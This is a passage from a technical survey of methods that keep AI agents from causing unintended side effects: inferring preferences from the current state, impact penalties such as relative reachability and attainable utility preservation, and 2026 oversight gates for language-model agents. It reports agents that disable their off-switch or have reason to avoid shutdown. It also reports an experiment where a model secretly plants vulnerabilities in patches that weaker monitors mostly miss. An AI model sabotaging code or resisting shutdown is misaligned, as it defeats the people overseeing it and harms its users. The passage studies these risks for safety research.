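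Uncertainty about Alice's starting point weakens the inferred penalty for breaking vases in the ordinary vase room, because in many of the pasts that the robot now considers, she had no chance to break one. But it also removes the small positive weight that the robot mistakenly gave carpets when it knew where she started. The robot had made that error because most of her possible paths crossed a carpet.

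The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, almost any goal could explain her one or two actions, and it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice took care not to break it, but it gets worse at learning what to do. If Alice collected only two apples in 100 steps, the robot infers that she didn't want apples very much. In the battery world, the only explanation left is that Alice waited until the 98th step to use the battery, which fits no preference well. In these tests, a robot that assumed the wrong length of time did no worse than one that followed the proxy alone.

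The method may work less well in real homes, because the calculation treats s₀ as the end of Alice's plan and people are often in the middle of one. A robot that arrives the day before she moves out will find the rooms full of boxes and might infer that she wants them there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that seeing only part of a long plan could lead to bad inferences, but they don't know how serious this problem would be.

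### Learned features and sampled pasts

Adding up every possible past is feasible only if the world has few states. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the blog post, samples pasts instead. Its method, Deep RLSP, simulates backward from s₀ with two neural networks. An *inverse policy* predicts which action led to the current state, and an *inverse dynamics model* predicts which state came before it. After up to ten steps back, the method simulates forward under the current reward and compares the features of the two runs, much as in the formula above.

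Another network replaces the hand-written features. It learns from random movements to encode each state as 30 numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Lindner and colleagues trained this encoder separately because a single observed state can't determine both the features and their weights. If the features and weights were learned together, a reward of 1 for s₀ and 0 for every other state could explain s₀.

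They tested the method on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained each robot on the true reward, then had Deep RLSP infer a reward from one or more states taken from the robot's runs. The table gives average scores over three attempts. "Resemblance" is a simpler method that ignores the past and rewards states similar to the observed one. GAIL is an imitation method that also receives the robot's action and the state that followed.

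| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Resemblance, 1 state | GAIL, 1 transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah, run forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, hop forward | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 | 990 |

Deep RLSP clearly learned something from a single state, but the simpler method learned more on three of the four tasks. A MuJoCo state includes the speed of every joint, so one snapshot of a running cheetah almost specifies running. The pendulum result is also weaker than it looks, because the spread of the scores implies that one attempt nearly succeeded and the other two failed, and because the networks had trained partly on runs of an expert that could already balance the pendulum. The hopper scores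 come from a version of the task that deducts points for falling. When a fall ended the run instead, Deep RLSP scored only 68 from one state.

Simulating the past mattered more for a more unusual skill, balancing on the cheetah's front leg. From one state, Deep RLSP learned a rough version, although the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. The resemblance method did not learn anything similar. Lindner and colleagues judged this by watching videos, because no true reward for balancing exists. They also found that training harder on the inferred reward, which is itself a proxy, made the balancing and jumping worse.

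None of these tasks involves a side effect. To test side effects, Lindner and colleagues returned to the five grid worlds, where Deep RLSP behaved just as RLSP had. But they supplied the features by hand, because nothing in a grid distinguishes the cell with the purple door from any other cell. The experiments therefore don't show whether a robot that learns its own features would avoid breaking a vase. They also had no general way to balance the inferred reward against the proxy. They increased the weight of the inferred reward until the robot's behavior changed. This worked because they had deliberately chosen proxies that lead to bad behavior, but a designer who didn't know whether the proxy was bad wouldn't know when to stop increasing the weight.

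Deep RLSP's inverse models were also hard to train, and their errors built up so quickly that simulating 30 steps back gave worse results than simulating 10. The method needed an accurate simulator, since rewards inferred using a learned model of the world did not work in the real task. In the MuJoCo tests, the "human" and the robot had the same body, so the robot could copy the behavior it inferred.

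### Tidying without a simulated past

Little work from 2025 or 2026 builds directly on RLSP. The closest research is on robots that put household objects away. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange objects in virtual pantries, fridges and other furniture. They then gave a language model several of a person's earlier arrangements and a partly filled shelf, and asked it where the remaining objects should go. It matched the person's choice 59% of the time. A method that used only the current shelf was right 37% of the time for new users, and 31% when the type of furniture was also new. The earlier arrangements probably explain some of this gap, but the weaker method also lacked a language model's general knowledge.

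These systems imitate an arrangement without accounting for how it came about. If a guest leaves a coffee mug in the fridge, that can count as a preference, and Ramachandruni and Chernova report that their method is sensitive to such accidents. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, tested this by misplacing two of the ten objects already in a room. The accuracy of Ramachandruni and Chernova's method fell only from 24.3% to 22.9%, and the accuracy of Collin and Ayub's fell from 35.9% to 35.4%. However, a language model generated the users and their habits, and both methods were so inaccurate to begin with that the test is weak evidence about robots good enough to use.

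Deliberate edits avoid the problem because the robot knows that a person moved the object and why. Ngui and colleagues also plan to use edits in which the person moves an object only until the robot's motion becomes acceptable, which could show how strong a preference is. A room that was arranged before the robot arrived seldom allows such an exact measurement.

### Old tasks, messy rooms and oxygen

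RLSP can correct the weight of a feature that the robot already computes. It can use an unnamed feature only if an encoder happens to capture it, and it can't use a feature that the robot doesn't represent at all. The robot also needs an accurate model of the world. If it could tell a dusty vase from a clean one but didn't know that dust settles by itself, it would conclude that Alice had put effort into making her vase dusty.

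Even a correct inference may include too much, because Alice's past actions reveal both what she protects and what she was trying to get done, and the robot needs only the first. Picking apples unasked counts as success in the test, but if Alice had sent the robot to fetch the mail, it might have stayed in the orchard. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the two by looking for preferences that people with different tasks share. For example, several people might head for different doors but all avoid the vase. They also suggest that the robot could ask Alice about conflicts between the inferred and specified rewards instead of adding them together.

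The assumption that the present state reflects what people want is least reliable when they have lacked the time or power to change it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A model that left out his other commitments would infer that he prefers a messy room. A shared home is even harder to learn from, because RLSP assumes that one person produced its state, which is actually a compromise among people who interfere with one another.

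Some of the things people value most do not result from human action. Shah and colleagues point out that the atmosphere contains the oxygen people need despite human action, not because of it. No simulated past would show people preserving that oxygen, so a robot using RLSP would not learn that it matters. This hardly affects a household robot, but it could be a serious problem for a system able to alter the atmosphere. A robot that avoided large changes in general would leave the oxygen alone, regardless of what it had inferred about people.

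## Penalizing change when the important features are unknown

A robot that avoided changing things would spare the oxygen without learning anything about people. Impact regularization builds this caution into the reward by subtracting a penalty for how much the agent changes the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

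R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified. The penalty measures change from a baseline state b, d gives the size of that change, and λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of change. Alice no longer has to mention vases, but she has to choose d, b and λ.

### Measuring change

A simple measure is whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, but so does breaking a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the lost possibilities instead. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

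reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, and the maximum is over all ways of behaving. If γ is below 1, distant states count for less. A state the robot can never get to has a reachability of 0. *Relative reachability* is the average loss over all states in the set S:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Suppose a room holds many vases that the robot can break but not mend, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, since that vase is intact in half of them. Breaking another puts half of the remaining states out of reach, so successive vases add penalties of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Every broken vase increases the total penalty, but the seventh adds less than 0.01.

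Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in a grid world where a box blocks the robot's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it aside and leaves it movable. The robot can't restore the exact starting position after either push. It earned 50 points for reaching the goal, lost 1 per step, and trained for 10,000 episodes. On a scale where 1 is the safe route and 0 is the corner, the simple measure scored 0, the same as no penalty, while relative reachability scored close to 1 on average over 20 runs. But the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the designer's true preferences, which the robot never saw. The result shows how well the penalty can work when its strength is well chosen, but a real designer would have to choose it without that information.

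Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the robot a set of extra reward functions and penalizes each action by how much it changes the robot's ability to pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" penalizes a robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of extra goals. The penalty starts with the sum Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides this sum by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the goals' rewards don't matter, and multiplies it by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. The extra goals can be random, because breaking a vase interferes with every goal that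 involves the vase, and the true reward may be one of them. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that is about to be switched off can keep its abilities by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In a test of this case, the agent using AUP left the switch alone, while the one using relative reachability disabled it.

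*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for tasks such as building gray cells in marked areas. Its reward ignored the green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far these ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The only extra goal came from a neural network trained on 100,000 random steps to compress the agent's view into one number.

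In the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of an agent trained without a penalty and caused 39% of that agent's side effects. A simpler penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, usually left the agent with no reward. In the three tasks without random cells, AUP caused between 28% and about 75% of the unpenalized agent's side effects, and in one of them it also earned less reward. The simpler penalty prevented more side effects than AUP in two of these three tasks. The researchers tested every agent in the environments it had trained in.

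Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for staying able to complete tasks it might be given later, counting only tasks it could also have completed under the baseline. If actions have predictable results, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

These measures don't require a list of features, so they can protect a feature that nobody named. But if a feature isn't represented at all, such as whether the baby next door is awake, the measures can't protect it because changing it never affects the penalty.

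### Choosing what to compare with

If the baseline for the penalty is the starting state, the robot has a reason to stop anything that changes by itself, as when it broke the toy train to keep it still. Most proposals therefore compare the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, either since the start or only at the latest step.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper shows a problem with using inaction since the start as the baseline for measuring change. In their example, a robot gets 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The robot gets its points, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. This behavior, called *offsetting*, occurred under relative reachability with γ below 1. With γ equal to 1,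 the robot left the vase safe, because moving a vase is reversible and so incurred no penalty.

The *stepwise* baseline, which is inaction at the latest step, removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back. The robot is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and putting the vase back doesn't cancel that penalty. On its own, though, this baseline can miss delayed damage. Once a robot has dropped a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the robot does next, so a comparison at that point shows no difference. Calculating the penalty therefore requires simulating what follows from the action and from doing nothing, and comparing the two futures.

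But sometimes the robot should undo what it did. In an example from the future-tasks paper, a robot opens the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalizes the robot for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, and the robot leaves the door open. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start, it includes an intact vase, so the robot has a reason to close the door.

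One remedy is to measure change against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start, and to keep rewarding the robot for as long as its task stays done, so that it would lose reward by returning the vase to the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent this offsetting may also outweigh the penalty for real side effects. Some tasks also have no finishing point, and a robot that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down. They would rather use a causal model to separate the consequences of the task, such as the unbroken vase, from the steps that led to it, such as the open door. They leave the problem open for tasks without a goal state.

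In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise based on time. Undoing a recent change is often just tidying up, while reversing an old one can hurt people who have since made decisions that depend on it.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe. A robot driving on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline compares each action with that crash, so the penalty won't stop the robot from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The baseline of inaction since the start has the same problem if the robot takes over a moving car. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to know enough about driving to specify it.

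### Setting the price of change

The vase example from the start shows how narrow the useful range of λ can be. The route over the vase earns 16 points and the detour earns 14. Suppose that breaking the vase counts as 1 unit of change, that either route causes 6 other unavoidable units, and that doing nothing scores 0. The robot prefers the detour to the route over the vase only if λ is above 2, and to doing nothing only if λ is below 14/6, or about 2.33.

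| λ | Short route | Detour | Nothing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | −8.5 | −7 | 0 | Stays still |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | Stays still |
| 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0 | Breaks the vase |

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the robot does something useful. But if a designer lowers λ from 3.5 in steps of 1, the robot goes straight from staying still to breaking the vase. Lindner and colleagues give this as the reason the procedure is insufficient in general. Smaller steps would help here, but if the unavoidable change were 7 units or more, no value of λ would produce the detour.

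Unavoidable change is largest in chaotic surroundings, because even an ordinary movement eventually changes many details, including the weather. A robot that predicts consequences more accurately will count more of these changes, which can make it less willing to act. Coarser features would leave out some of them, but a designer may have little control over the features an advanced system uses.

### Large changes and bad changes

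Lindner and colleagues mainly object that the size of a change doesn't show how bad it is. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for its production rate and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. Several reactions yield the product. If one releases a small amount of mostly toxic waste and another releases a larger amount of oxygen, the system chooses the toxic one. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if λ is high and still prefers the toxic reaction if λ is lower. If both reactions are equally productive, a system with no penalty would have no preference between them, so in that case the penalty causes the harm. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if this cost nothing.

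Mass is a crude measure, and a defender of impact penalties could argue that value-based measures do better. AUP's extra goals could include keeping the river drinkable, which toxic waste would make harder and oxygen would not. The designer could also weight some goals more heavily or penalize only losses. Lindner and colleagues accept that this can separate good changes from bad ones, but they argue that someone must then specify goals that reflect human values well enough in every state the system might reach, which is a reward design problem with the same risk of omissions.

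The rejoinder is right that random goals give no protection here, since a random goal is as likely to depend on the oxygen as on the poison. AUP also measures what the agent can do, and poisoned water may not stop a machine from doing anything. Random goals succeeded in games where the harm was a disturbance or an irreversible change, which is what the penalty measures. Still, a list of goals can be much shorter than a list of harms. Turner and colleagues suggest reusing what an agent learned in earlier jobs, such as handling vases and cleaning, so that it becomes sensitive to anything that would interfere with them. Someone still has to choose the jobs, but they don't have to foresee every way a vase could be broken.

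### How the three approaches relate

The designer's full reward can be split into a part about the task and a part about how to treat everything else. Impact penalties are a guess at the second part. Lindner and colleagues call penalizing large changes a "coarse approximation". The approximation relies on Shah and colleagues' observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. It is therefore reasonable in a tidy home, but poor in a house with a gas leak, where the current state is not what people want.

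Reward Learning by Simulating the Past replaces this guess with evidence of what people worked to produce. That is why its robot picked more apples but broke the far-away vase, whereas robots with a general penalty left the apples and the vase alone. Because the method learns from the starting state, Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere with moving things, but it didn't in the toy train test.

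Inverse Reward Design with worst-case planning comes close to an impact penalty if the robot's initial state is the reference point. Suppose the robot knows only that a feature's weight lies between −λ and λ, independently of the other weights. A plan that changes this feature by Δ could then lose up to λ|Δ| compared with staying put, so worst-case planning subtracts λ|Δ| from the plan's score. This subtraction is an impact penalty in which λ represents the robot's uncertainty. If the proxy reward has already settled the weight of dirt, the robot can cross dirt without this penalty, whereas a general impact penalty also applies to familiar changes.

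This selectivity depends on the proxy reward being correct in training, which an impact penalty doesn't require. With either method, the agent avoids unexpected good outcomes as well as bad ones.

### Holding attributes fixed and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that there are remedies in the model where an incomplete proxy drives unmentioned attributes to their minimum. Their proofs assume the same compactness condition that guarantees the damage. They also assume that U is concave and C is convex, which loosely means that each further unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses no less of the budget.

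Proposition 2 covers a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy equal to the true utility with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the gain may be tiny. In the content recommendation example, the system starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), and if it has to keep diversity and well-being at 6.78, almost nothing is left in the budget to raise revenue or engagement. The larger difficulty is that the robot must hold many attributes fixed without being given a list of them. Designers can penalize change in general to try to do this without the list, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that a robust version will remain hard to build.

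Their other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. This guarantees nothing by itself. A robot could gain a trace of revenue while destroying a huge amount of diversity before the first update, so by Proposition 3 the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a counted one. They also define the *sensitivity* of attribute i as

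(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

or roughly how much utility the human gets from spending a little more of the budget on it. Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy contains the attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities, then any small efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. By Proposition 4, improvement continues as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the human to update the proxy before it leaves the region where this holds.

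In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so A + B is the right proxy. A + B remains the right proxy until the attributes reach (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and true utility is at its maximum of 20. A designer who checked the sensitivities would stop there, before true utility declines. In other cases this process can stop below the optimum, because the guarantee no longer holds once the most sensitive attribute outside the proxy ties with those inside it.

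Proposition 5 combines the remedies. At each update, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed. As long as attributes differ in sensitivity, the robot can improve the outcome by trading one for another, so the process ends only at an optimum. However, the human has to know the sensitivity of every attribute to choose the proxy. The combination therefore helps when a designer can't convey every attribute at once, but not when the designer has overlooked one, such as the state of a vase.

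### Penalties and gates for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. They replace the Q-values, which would be impractical to compute for such agents, with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for that action and its score for a cautious baseline action. Their method also adjusts λ after every action:

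new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η is the step size. Harmful actions raise λ, and harmless ones slowly lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss approaches α or less, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless, that the overseers score every other action differently from it, and that someone observes the loss.

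They tested this on 300 real software issues. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a vulnerability in the thorough one. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, and the minimal patch served as the baseline. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the expected result of choosing at random between the minimal and thorough patches, with the odds set to produce the same rate of vulnerabilities.

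| Rule | Patches with a vulnerability | Issues solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of harm close to the target or below it, but it solved barely more issues than flipping a weighted coin to make the decisions would have. The overseers apparently had trouble telling a sabotaged patch from a sound one. The penalty did better in a text adventure with ethical choices, where a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

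Adjusting λ in this way doesn't widen a narrow range of useful values. If no value gives behavior that is both useful and safe, the method alternates between cautious and harmful behavior, with harm occurring at the rate the user has accepted. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method doesn't suit rare catastrophes. It also learns only from detected harm, so it can't adjust to damage nobody thought to measure.

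*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents that do favors for one team at the possible expense of an absent one. The penalty cut the share of risky favors that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favors the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty applies to a harm that the researchers had named, so it doesn't address unspecified features.

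Other recent systems also consider whether changes are irreversible, but use this to decide when to stop an agent. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far other tools could reverse or compensate for an agent's actions, and blocks actions that are too hard to undo. In *CASEL* (2026), reversibility determines whether the agent may try an action in a sandbox or ask for approval, but doesn't change the action's estimated cost. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label each tool by its effect and require the user's confirmation before any destructive call. They count sending an email as destructive because the recipient can't unread it. The small models they trained on these rules asked for confirmation much less often when using unfamiliar tools.

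With this kind of gate, designers don't have to decide how heavily to penalize change, but someone still has to label what each tool does. The gate would also miss some of the unauthorized changes that SABENCH counts. For example, an agent can usually delete a stray comment on a support ticket, so a test of reversibility would allow the comment.
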